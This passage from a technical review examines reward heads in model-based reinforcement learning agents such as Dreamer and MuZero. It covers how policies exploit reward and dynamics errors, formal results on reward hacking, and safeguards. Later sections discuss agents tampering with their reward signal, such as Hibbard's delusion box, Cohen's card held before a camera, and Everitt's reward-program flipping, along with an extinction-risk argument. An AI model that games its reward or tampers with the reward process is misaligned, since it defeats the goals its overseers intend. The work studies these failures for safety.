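The best support is indirect. Imagination training starts from a policy that imitates human players and improves it using only predicted rewards and the values learned from them. Hafner and colleagues tested both policies in the real game, over 1,000 episodes each:

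| Item obtained | Before imagination training | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The agent also became faster, reaching iron ore in successful episodes after 9.9 minutes on average instead of 14.3. The reward head could probably tell success from failure in imagined scenes, since these gains would have been unlikely otherwise.

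The reward head's predictions need not have been accurate, however. Dreamer 4's policy update uses only whether a return was above or below the value estimate, not by how much. If the head predicted 0.6 for successes and 0.2 for failures, the policy could learn much the same thing as from 1 and 0. Training also penalizes the policy for moving away from the one that imitates humans, and imagined rollouts start from recorded situations. The head therefore worked mostly on scenes close to human play, so the gains are little evidence of how well it predicts reward in other scenes.

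Dreamer 4's reward head learns while the transformer receives video representations with varying amounts of added noise. This probably helps it predict reward from imagined frames, which are also imperfect.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model, with tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. This tests the dynamics under freely chosen actions, but not the reward head. During play, items in the imagined inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which could affect rewards. Several of Dreamer 4's tasks are to craft an item, so if an iron pickaxe appeared in the imagined inventory without the agent having made it, the head might predict a success that would not occur in the real game.

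People could label a random sample of imagined rollouts as successes or failures to test directly whether the reward head judges the imagined scenes correctly. Running the same actions in the real game from the same starting points, as *Biased Dreams* did in simpler environments, would test the dynamics and the head together. The difference between the two error rates would indicate how much of the error comes from the dynamics.

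*Dream to Remember* (2026), a project on robot policies, is more cautious about reward in imagination. In one world model, the reward is a small frozen classifier's prediction, from the latent state, of whether the robot has completed its task. The classifier learned from demonstrations, with states after completion as positive examples and a sample of the other states as negative ones, so it had no examples of failures outside the demonstrations. An imagined rollout ends once the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90%, which stops the policy from collecting further reward after completion. The project trains no reward model for its second world model, on the grounds that this world model is not accurate enough to optimize a policy in.

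## Whether policies exploit the reward head's errors

A policy exploits the reward head when it chooses a behavior because the head predicts too much reward for it. The policy has to find the error and change its behavior in response, so even large errors do no harm if no policy ever reaches them. Errors that the policy does find can mislead it badly, even when the head's average error on recorded data is small.

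### Why optimization finds overestimates

Suppose an agent compares ten plans that would all return 5, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest prediction, which on average is about 6.5. With 100 plans it is about 7.5, and with 1,000 about 8.2. The overestimate comes from picking the maximum of several unbiased predictions. It does no harm here because all the plans are equally good, but when plans differ, the agent can choose an overrated plan worth 4 over a correctly rated one worth 5.

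Dreamer's actor gradually raises the probability of actions whose predicted return exceeds the critic's estimate, and some exceed it only because the reward head is wrong. MuZero's search visits actions with high predicted returns more often, and the policy prior then learns to match the visit counts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, contrasts planning, where a wrong prediction affects the next action, with learning in imagination, where the error spreads through the policy and value updates. MuZero has both problems because it acts on its search results and also trains on them.

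### Why online learning leaves underestimates in place

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 1, enter a left room worth 0, or enter a right room worth 2. The reward head predicts 3 for the left room and 0 for the right room. The agent enters the left room and records a reward of 0, and training lowers the prediction. It then goes back to the safe option. Because the prediction for the right room is still 0, the agent never enters it or records the reward of 2, and it earns 1 less than it could each time.

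The errors that survive online learning should therefore mostly be underestimates of reward in places the agent doesn't go. Random exploration corrects some of them, but not those in places that are hard to reach. DreamerV3's actor mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its action probabilities, so if there are four actions, each has a probability of at least 0.25%. If entering the right room takes five actions in a row at this minimum probability, the chance is about one in 10 trillion.

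In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found such underestimates in learned values. They took value networks from a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner to control a running robot dog, and used them to evaluate episodes from a much stronger policy. The values were far too low and almost the same for every episode, which suggests that the agent had never seen such good behavior. Networks from an agent trained with the planner, which tries many random action sequences, also underestimated the values, but by much less.

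Real experience corrects the reward head's overestimate for a latent state only if it produces that state. If Dreamer imagines a high-reward scene that cannot occur, the agent takes the actions that seemed to lead there and ends up somewhere else. Training on the new data corrects the dynamics model's prediction of where those actions lead, but the reward head still overestimates the reward for the impossible scene. MuZero corrects such errors more directly because it trains its reward predictions on the latent states it reaches by unrolling its model along the actions the agent took.

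In offline learning, the agent collects no new data that could correct either kind of error. The policy can choose actions that are absent from the data, which then contains no rewards to check the predictions against. According to *Physical AI*, DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots, keeps updating its model with data from the latest policy, while Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of recordings. Dreamer 4 also freezes its reward head during imagination training, so continuing that training doesn't correct any overestimates the policy can reach.

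### How much return an error can cost

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the difference between a policy's real return J and its return Ĵ in a learned model:

```
| J(π) − Ĵ(π) |  ≤      1
                     ─────── · ε_rew
                      1 − γ

                            γ L_r (1 + L_π)
                  +  ─────────────────────────────── · ε_dyn
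                     (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))
```

Here ε_rew is the largest error in predicted reward for any state and action, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state. The Lipschitz constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how fast the outputs of the dynamics, reward and policy, respectively, can change with their inputs. For example, if L_π is 0.5, moving the state by 1 changes the action by at most 0.5.

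With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the multiplier on reward error is 1/0.1 = 10. It is the discounted sum of an equal error at every step. The multiplier on dynamics error is

0.9 × 1 × 1.5 / (0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5)) = 1.35 / 0.0325 ≈ 41.5

The dynamics model's errors can affect the return more than the reward head's errors because they make the imagined state drift away from the real one. If the two states are a distance d apart, the actions differ by up to 0.5d, so the next states differ by up to 0.5 × 1.5d = 0.75d, plus a new error of ε_dyn. The drift is at most 1, 1.75 and 2.31 times ε_dyn after one, two and three steps, and it approaches 4 times ε_dyn. If the reward head's error and ε_dyn are both 0.01, the return can be off by about 0.1 because of the reward head and 0.42 because of the dynamics.

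If an agent plans in the model and chooses the policy with the highest imagined return, that policy's real return is at most twice the same bound below that of the best real policy, provided that both policies satisfy the assumptions.

Those assumptions are strong. The dynamics must be deterministic, but Dreamer samples its latent states. The product γL_f(1 + L_π) must also be below 1, so with Dreamer's γ of 0.997, small differences between states could hardly grow from one step to the next. An agent that picks among discrete actions can switch abruptly between them, which violates the smoothness condition. If the other constants in the example stayed the same, raising γ to 0.997 would increase the two multipliers to 333 and about 1,976.

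The errors in the bound are also worst cases over all states, including those outside the data, so recorded experience is not enough to measure them. Timor and colleagues checked the inequality in 525 small problems where they could calculate everything. It held in all of them. The bound was about 65 times the actual gap at the median, but in the least favorable problems the gap reached 99.9% of the bound.

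A separate synthetic experiment measured how quickly each error falls as training data increase. Ten times as many examples reduced the squared reward error by a factor of about 9, but the squared dynamics error by only about 1.3. Together with the larger multiplier, this suggests that dynamics errors may often do more harm than reward errors. However, the experiment used a smooth reward at every step, and a reward head learns rare rewards much more slowly.

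### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

Some reward errors average out over many rollouts. Timor and colleagues analyze Reinforce, the method that trains DreamerV3's actor. If each reward has an independent error with a mean of zero, the policy gradient is still correct on average. The noise only adds variance, which falls in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts.

A systematic error behaves differently. Let b(s, a) be the amount by which a predicted reward is too high in a given state, and let B be the expected discounted sum of b over a rollout. With K rollouts, the expected squared error of the gradient is

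V/K + ‖∇B‖²

where V is the variance from a single rollout. If V is 10 and ∇B has length 0.5, the total is 10.25 for one rollout, 0.35 for 100 and 0.251 for 10,000. More rollouts cannot bring it below 0.25.

A reward head's error is systematic in this sense because the head makes the same error each time the policy returns to the same latent state. Imagining more rollouts makes the actor more confident in an overrated behavior without making the prediction any better. Noise in the recorded rewards is less of a problem, since the head can average it out over many training examples. An error that is equal everywhere does no harm either in rollouts of fixed length, because the policy cannot gain by changing its behavior. The harmful errors are those that differ between behaviors. (The result assumes that rollouts follow the true dynamics, so it isolates the reward head's contribution.)

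### When two rewards must disagree about some policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a substitute reward, or proxy, could make the true return worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The single missing room can never outweigh a difference in the other two.

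The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has a higher proxy return than the second (0.6 versus 0.5) but a lower true return (0.6 versus 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities, then two reward functions are hackable on that set unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, so it is linear in those visit counts. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same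 direction, some small change increases one and decreases the other. The theorem still applies if the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

For any finite set of policies, some proxy reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward without being hackable, as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that condition, which was missing from the original statement. A trained reward head won't necessarily be such a proxy.

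*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for learned dynamics, where the reward function stays the same but the transition probabilities differ. The earlier proof doesn't carry over because return is not linear in these probabilities, but the result for large sets of policies is the same. Two sets of dynamics must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee safe imperfect dynamics.

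Skalse's theorem applies when the reward head is wrong, with the head as the proxy reward and the environment's reward as the true one. Its counterpart applies when the reward is right but the dynamics are wrong. Dreamer and MuZero can have both errors at once. The general theorem from which the counterpart follows covers this case, because it compares any two value functions over the same states and actions. All these results assume a finite number of states. They also assume a set of policies that can vary freely in every state, which a neural network with limited capacity may not provide.

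### The safe horizon

Large sets of policies always contain some conflict between an imperfect model and reality, but the conflict may be tiny. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore counts only pairs of policies where reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

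Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action, and 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead the agent effectively looks. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon H is 11 steps. Solving the formula for ε or δ shows how quickly the guarantee weakens:

| Discount γ | Highest possible return | Largest conflict possible if δ = 1% | δ needed to keep conflicts below 1 |
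|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 256 | 0.0009% |

With the discount that Dreamer and MuZero use, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step has almost no guarantee left.

The reward term in Timor and colleagues' bound gives a similar limit for the reward head. If the dynamics are exact and no predicted reward is off by more than ε_rew, no conflict can exceed ε_rew/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.997, a maximum error of 0.01 allows conflicts of up to 3.3. This limit grows in proportion to the horizon, while the limit for small dynamics errors grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

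The theorems show that conflicting pairs of policies exist, but not that training finds them. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also covers cases where a complicated behavior would earn a high true return but a low proxy return, and an optimizer is unlikely to find such behavior. They cite experiments with hand-written proxy rewards in which optimization led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Those proxies were chosen to test for the problem, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often policies exploit reward heads trained on the environment's own rewards.

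### Measured gaps between imagined and real return

Spieler and Behnke found little sign of exploitation in an agent based on the first Dreamer. At each step, the agent starts from the policy's action sequences, improves them with the gradient of predicted return, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. In Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, predicted and actual return differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each.

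They attribute this to the short 15-step prediction horizon and to replanning after every real observation. The agent also compared only five action sequences and improved each with a single gradient step, so it had few chances to find an overestimate. They did not report the comparison for other tasks.

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced the agent MBPO, gives a similar result for a simulated one-legged robot. MBPO trains its policy on short rollouts from a learned model. A trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the environment, which suggests that the policy wasn't exploiting the model.

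Dreamer 4, which learns offline, provides indirect evidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of hacking, in which the policy that is best under the proxy reward earns a lower true return than a reference policy. In the real game, Dreamer 4 outperformed the human-imitating policy it started from, which shows that training on predicted rewards did not cause this kind of failure. But training also penalized the agent for moving away from that policy, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it maximized predicted reward without the penalty.

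Other measurements found serious errors in the agent's favor. *Biased Dreams* found systematically overestimated rewards in imagined rollouts. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran several saved versions of a robot policy from matched starting situations in learned world models and in a simulator, then compared their success rates. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for weaker versions of the policy, which made good and bad versions look more alike than they were. The paper's explanation is that a world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations can keep predicting success when a policy departs from them.

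*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) provides the clearest case of exploitation. It trained a policy inside a learned simulator of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, with imagined games of up to 1,400 steps, far longer than Dreamer's rollouts. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, and each time it fell to eight wins or fewer after four to six more updates. No measurement inside the simulator tracked the decline. Imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for the number of kills in real games.

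The policy was learning to avoid fights because the simulator gave too much experience for safe play, and a penalty for dying made avoiding fights look even better. The reward was the game's own with adjusted weights, not the output of a learned reward head, so the policy was exploiting errors in the dynamics. A learned reward head can also have errors, but the experiment doesn't show how often policies exploit them.

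The collapses happened even though the simulator was training on the policy's newest real games throughout. Online data can therefore fail to correct a model before the policy exploits it. The new data still helped. Kieto froze one version of the simulator from before this retraining and one from after it, then continued training the same policy in each. The policy's win rate on one side of the game started at 53% and ended at 49.0% in the old simulator and 58.2% in the retrained one.

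### Short rollouts

The simplest safeguard is to keep imagined rollouts short and start them from recorded situations, as DreamerV3 and MBPO do. The imagined states then have little time to drift from the data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines this by making rollouts longer where the model's estimated uncertainty is low.

A drawback of short rollouts is that distant rewards affect the policy only through the critic. *When to Trust Your Model* found its model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them still produced a worse policy than training on shorter ones.

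Short rollouts also do little to limit the effect of a reward head that predicts too much reward for a familiar state. If the prediction is too high by 1, the critic learns to include the error, which then spreads to earlier states over successive rollouts. With γ = 0.997, the estimated value of a state 100 steps earlier can be too high by 0.74, even though no rollout is longer than 15 steps.

### Training the critic on recorded rewards

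DreamerV3's critic loss on replayed sequences corrects part of this error. Hafner and colleagues added it to improve value predictions in environments where rewards are hard to predict. The target combines a sequence's recorded rewards with the predicted returns of rollouts imagined from its states, so the recorded rewards affect the critic directly even if the reward head predicts them incorrectly.

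The correction is partial because this loss has only 0.3 times the weight of the loss on imagined rollouts. Suppose the value of a state consists only of the next reward, which is really 0 but which the head predicts to be 1. If the critic trains equally often on both targets, it settles at their weighted average:

(1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) / 1.3 ≈ 0.77

The recorded reward removes only about 23% of the overestimate. If the head predicts 0 when the real reward is 1, the critic learns a value of about 0.23, where it would otherwise learn 0. The actor still uses the wrong prediction for steps inside its rollouts, and replayed sequences don't correct errors in states that never occurred. The replayed rewards also partly reflect the actions of older policies, so giving the loss on replayed sequences more weight could make the critic's values rise more slowly when the policy improves.

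### Penalties for uncertainty

Another safeguard trains several networks on the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Spieler and Behnke subtract a penalty from the predicted return at each step. It is 0.01 times u, where

u = mean(q̂₁, …, q̂_M) × std(q̂₁, …, q̂_M)

and q̂₁ to q̂_M are the values predicted by the M networks. They also added this penalty to the planners of two trained agents, TD-MPC2 and its descendant BMPC. The table gives average scores over eight tasks from each benchmark.

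| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

One task, Reach, accounts for 97% of TD-MPC2's large drop on HumanoidBench. A humanoid robot has to touch a point with its hand, and the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty probably outweighed the reward there, because Reach has by far the highest scores in the benchmark and the penalty grows faster than the return. If all values are ten times as large, the formula's mean and standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the penalty grows a hundredfold while the return grows only tenfold. BMPC also lost points in Reach, but its total over the other seven tasks rose by 28%.

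On the robot-dog task, BMPC's episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on how the agent chose its actions. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the actual error in the values, at 0.46 to 0.68. Networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake. If a door is open exactly when a light is on in the training data, several reward heads may all learn to rely on the light and then agree on a wrong prediction for a lit room with a closed door.

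A penalty for uncertainty also conflicts with exploration. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contrasts MOReL, an offline method that treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends, with methods such as R-Max that explore uncertain regions. Avoiding those regions is sensible offline because the agent cannot gather new data, but online it keeps the agent away from the states it would have to visit to correct an underestimate.

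A related safeguard keeps the policy close to one that has already worked. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect on its search. Kieto penalized the policy for moving away from the version that had won the most real games, and in a test from the same starting policy, this prevented the collapse. With the penalty and without the reward deduction for dying, the policy reached a 70.2% win rate on one side of the game. The method requires many real games. The project played about 46,000, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. Such a penalty can also block a good strategy that differs a lot from the trusted one.

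### Asking for rewards on imagined states

The safeguards above limit the damage from reward errors but do not correct the reward head itself. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that does correct it. ReQueST uses a learned model to generate imagined behavior, asks a person to label that behavior, and trains the reward model on the labels. It chooses what to show the person by optimizing the imagined behavior for four objectives, including high predicted reward and disagreement between several reward models. Searching for high predicted reward finds the same overestimates that a policy would exploit, so the person can correct them before the policy acts on them.

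In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), a person accepts or rejects each state in a question, which makes the state a positive or negative training example. The agent doesn't have to visit a state to get a label for it, so the method can correct underestimates of reward as well as overestimates, and can do so offline.

The main drawback of ReQueST is the human time it takes, and people must also be able to understand the questions. Dreamer's decoder can turn a latent state into an image for a person to judge, but MuZero would need an additional decoder. If the image leaves out a small object that determines the reward, the person could give the wrong label. ReQueST also can't correct errors in the dynamics model. In HarmonyDream's lever example, a person would correctly label the imagined raised lever as a success, but the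 policy would still learn the wrong movement.

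## Whether the reward head is the agent's goal

Anyone who calls a policy's behavior exploitation assumes that the agent should be pursuing something other than the reward head's output, such as the environment's reward. Researchers disagree about what a trained agent like this pursues. It could be the reward it receives, the head's prediction, the features of the world that the head responds to, or whatever its policy and value function have come to favor. In familiar situations these usually coincide. At the end of the corridor, the environment gives a reward, the head predicts one because it responds to the image of the goal, and the policy takes the agent there.

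If an experimenter freezes all the networks and stops giving reward, both agents keep walking to the goal. Neither agent's latent state takes reward as an input, so neither can detect the change unless the screen displays the score. Received reward can therefore affect their behavior only through training. At any given moment, the behavior has to come from the reward head's prediction, the features behind it, or the policy and value function.

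### The case that the head is an explicit objective

In Dreamer and MuZero, researchers can point to the quantity that the program maximizes, whereas with many trained networks they can only infer a goal from behavior. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives pseudo-code for an agent that predicts the states every possible policy would lead to, adds up the rewards that its current reward function assigns to them, and follows the policy with the highest total. MuZero approximates this calculation through search, with a value estimate in place of the more distant rewards. Dreamer approximates it by training an actor.

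The two agents use the reward head at different times. A trained DreamerV3 agent acts by computing a latent state and sampling an action from the actor, without using a predicted reward or value. If someone reversed all the head's predictions, the agent's behavior would not change until its actor had trained on new imagined rollouts.

MuZero uses the head for every move, so the same change could affect its next action. Suppose it can go left or right, and the episode then ends, so later value doesn't matter. The policy prior is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. The head originally predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and someone then swaps the two predictions. With MuZero's search formula and c = 1.25, the first eight or nine simulations still go left because of the prior. The bonus for right then exceeds the one for left, so the search tries right and gets the predicted reward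 of 1. Right ends up with about 41 of 50 visits. An agent that picks actions in proportion to visits would go right about 82% of the time.

With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, all 50 simulations would go left, and the swap would change nothing. The reward head can therefore change a decision only among actions whose prior is high enough for the search to try them. Both calculations assume that the first simulation, when all scores are zero, goes left, and they leave out the noise that MuZero adds to the prior during training.

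The value function also limits the reward head's direct influence. If the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.997, the discounted return is about 333. Five steps of predicted reward make up only 1.5% of that, and the value function supplies the rest.

Extra search helped MuZero little in Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari tests, but search helped it substantially in He and colleagues' experiments. Neither result separates the reward head's contribution from the value function's.

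### The case that reward trains the agent without becoming its goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this gives an agent no reason to seek reward itself. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot's network responds to the trash as it works, so the reward strengthens those responses. Even if the robot later learns that the button produces reward, those responses are not directed at pressing the button.

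A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as getting reward. The door-and-light example has the same ambiguity. Turner also objects to relying on theorems that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, because those theorems require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

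In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, a class of algorithms that includes Reinforce. In the essay itself, he expects the main lessons to carry over to model-based agents, but also expects their design to greatly affect what they come to value. He accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly, explicitly maximizes reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

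The reply fits MuZero better than Dreamer, because MuZero's search still compares predicted returns before each move, whatever habits earlier rewards have strengthened. DreamerV3's actor learns from predicted rewards through Reinforce, but it doesn't use reward predictions when choosing actions. Turner's argument therefore applies to the actor almost unchanged. Predicted rewards strengthened certain responses to latent states, and the reward head alone doesn't determine which features those responses depend on.

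But even MuZero may not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, which is an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. MuZero favors the future for which its reward head and value function predict more reward. If the head wrongly predicts a reward for opening an unfamiliar door, the agent opens the door and receives nothing. In this case the head is an objective for the search, but the agent is not pursuing the reward it actually receives.

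### Utility functions defined on a learned model

Before either family of agents existed, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining an agent's goal on the internal states of a model that the agent learns. The purpose was to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent manipulates its own observations to make it seem that it has reached its goal. The agent infers the most probable model q from its history h of actions and observations, and then computes

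u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states and u_q is the utility of that sequence together with the history. Utility then depends on what the agent's observations imply about the world, and not just on the observations themselves.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a bit that the agent can observe directly. The bit keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent guesses the next value at each step. It can watch the bit, or it can use a "delusion box" that replaces its observation with any value it chooses. If utility is 1 whenever the guess matches the next *observation*, the agent can use the box to make every guess match. If the guess has to match the *bit*, an agent that keeps watching is certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other:

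0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

If the agent uses the box permanently, it loses track of the bit and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard shows this for two examples but does not prove it in general. An agent that already had an accurate model of a deterministic environment would lose nothing if it stopped observing that environment.

A reward head is also a function of a learned model's state, but it is trained on recorded rewards. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer instead writes a description in advance, such as "John Smith is healthy", and once the agent has learned a model, a program matches the description to some structure in it. If the environment rewards guesses that match the bit, a reward head can learn that using the box doesn't increase reward. If the environment rewards guesses that match the observation, the head learns to predict a reward of 1 per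 step for using the box, and an agent that maximizes predicted reward will use it. Placing the reward function inside the model therefore doesn't prevent this when the recorded rewards depend on the manipulated observations.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), as Hibbard describes it, proposes an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from evidence how much weight to give each one. Such an agent could treat "the door determines reward" and "the light determines reward" as separate hypotheses, whereas a reward head combines them in one prediction. The two-hot distribution can express uncertainty about the size of the reward in a given state, but it does not identify the competing rules.

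Hibbard also proves that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment cannot access the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. The proof doesn't imply that a reward head stays fixed, because the training algorithm changes the head and the agent doesn't choose those changes.

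### When the model under a goal changes

A goal defined on a model's states can stop making sense when a better model replaces the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that has no atoms among its basic objects, the old definition no longer applies to anything in its model.

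De Blanc proposes translating the goal through a map φ, which assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A program chooses φ and a reverse map so that each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

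In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of the program mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal had a utility of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is the intuitive answer.

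Dreamer and MuZero face a milder version of this problem throughout joint training, because the encoder changes while the head is using its output. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one of two situations as (0.9, 0.1). A later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed head that outputs the first number would then predict 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the agent's preferences would reverse although nothing in the world had changed. They cite MuZero's recurrent internal state as an example of a state on which such a reward function could be defined.

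Joint training prevents this reversal on recorded experience because it keeps refitting the head to the recorded rewards. Dreamer 4 prevents it during imagination training by freezing both the transformer and the reward head.

However, refitting the head only restores agreement with the recorded rewards, while de Blanc's translation extends the old goal to every state of the new model. For states outside the data, a new encoder can change the predicted reward without any new evidence about reward. In the door-and-light example, rescaling the entries of the latent state changed the fitted head's prediction for an open door in the dark from 0.1 to 0.5. If the head is the goal, the agent's goal for unfamiliar situations can therefore drift during training. None of the Dreamer and MuZero experiments described above measured how much it drifts.

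### Reward for the state of the world or for the signal

The agent would have to learn what the reward is for even if its goal were received reward and the head were only an estimate of it. In that case, refitting the head would improve the estimate and leave the goal unchanged. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that observations cannot settle what the reward is for.

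In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past data fit two explanations equally well. The reward could depend on the number the box displays or on the number the computer receives.

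The two explanations predict different rewards only if something interferes between the box and the computer. Suppose the box displays 0.4, and the agent holds a card showing 1 in front of the camera. The first explanation predicts a reward of 0.4 and the second predicts 1. The agent records 1, because the recorded reward is always the signal that reached the computer, so no recorded reward can count against the second explanation. A reward head trained on this experience would also learn to predict 1 when the card covers the camera.

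An agent may have reason to try the card even if it assigns the second explanation a low probability. With γ = 0.997, an extra reward of 0.6 per step adds up to a discounted total of about 200. At a probability of 1%, the expected gain is about 2, so trying the card is worthwhile if doing so loses less than 2 in reward.

In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent planning for the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die, and says this follows from six assumptions in the paper. The step about reward requires the agent to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from and give some weight to the hypothesis that it comes from the signal itself. The agent must also plan experiments to test that hypothesis and be able to reach the signal.

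Dreamer and MuZero each have a single reward head instead of a set of competing explanations of reward. They score imagined futures as if the head's predictions were correct, so they assign no value to an experiment that would reveal what reward depends on. In an Atari game, the reward also goes directly from the game program to the training program, so there is no camera for the agent to cover. However, Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could perhaps use to maximize its score directly.

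An agent can also discover tampering by accident. If random exploration once puts the card in front of the camera, a reward of 1 enters the data, and the reward head can learn to predict it. Turner recognizes a similar risk with the reward button and suggests keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He expects that an agent that cares about putting away trash would then refuse to press the button, because the resulting training would make it care less about trash.

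Turner's expectation supports an objection to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that an agent can understand exactly how its reward arises and still pursue something else. A defender of their argument can answer that the agent's original motive doesn't matter if it keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it receives. A reward head does keep changing in this way. Dreamer and MuZero also don't model their own training, so they could not refuse the button for the reason Turner gives.

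### Judging a plan by the current or a future reward function

Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the program that computes reward, or it might change the information that this program receives, as with the card. To analyze changes to the program, they distinguish two ways of scoring a plan made at time k:

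```
future reward functions:    Σₜ R(Sₜ ; Θₜ)
current reward function:    Σₜ R(Sₜ ; Θₖ)
```

In these formulas, Sₜ is the state at a later time t, Θₜ is the reward function at that time, and Θₖ is the reward function when the agent makes the plan. An agent that uses the upper formula can raise its score by changing the future reward function to give higher rewards. With the lower formula, that change does not directly raise the score.

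In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want a reward of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the reward program starts with the two signs reversed. The agent can flip these signs by stepping on certain tiles, or correct them by visiting the user. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the original program gives a reward of 0, while a program with both values set to +1 gives a reward of 2.

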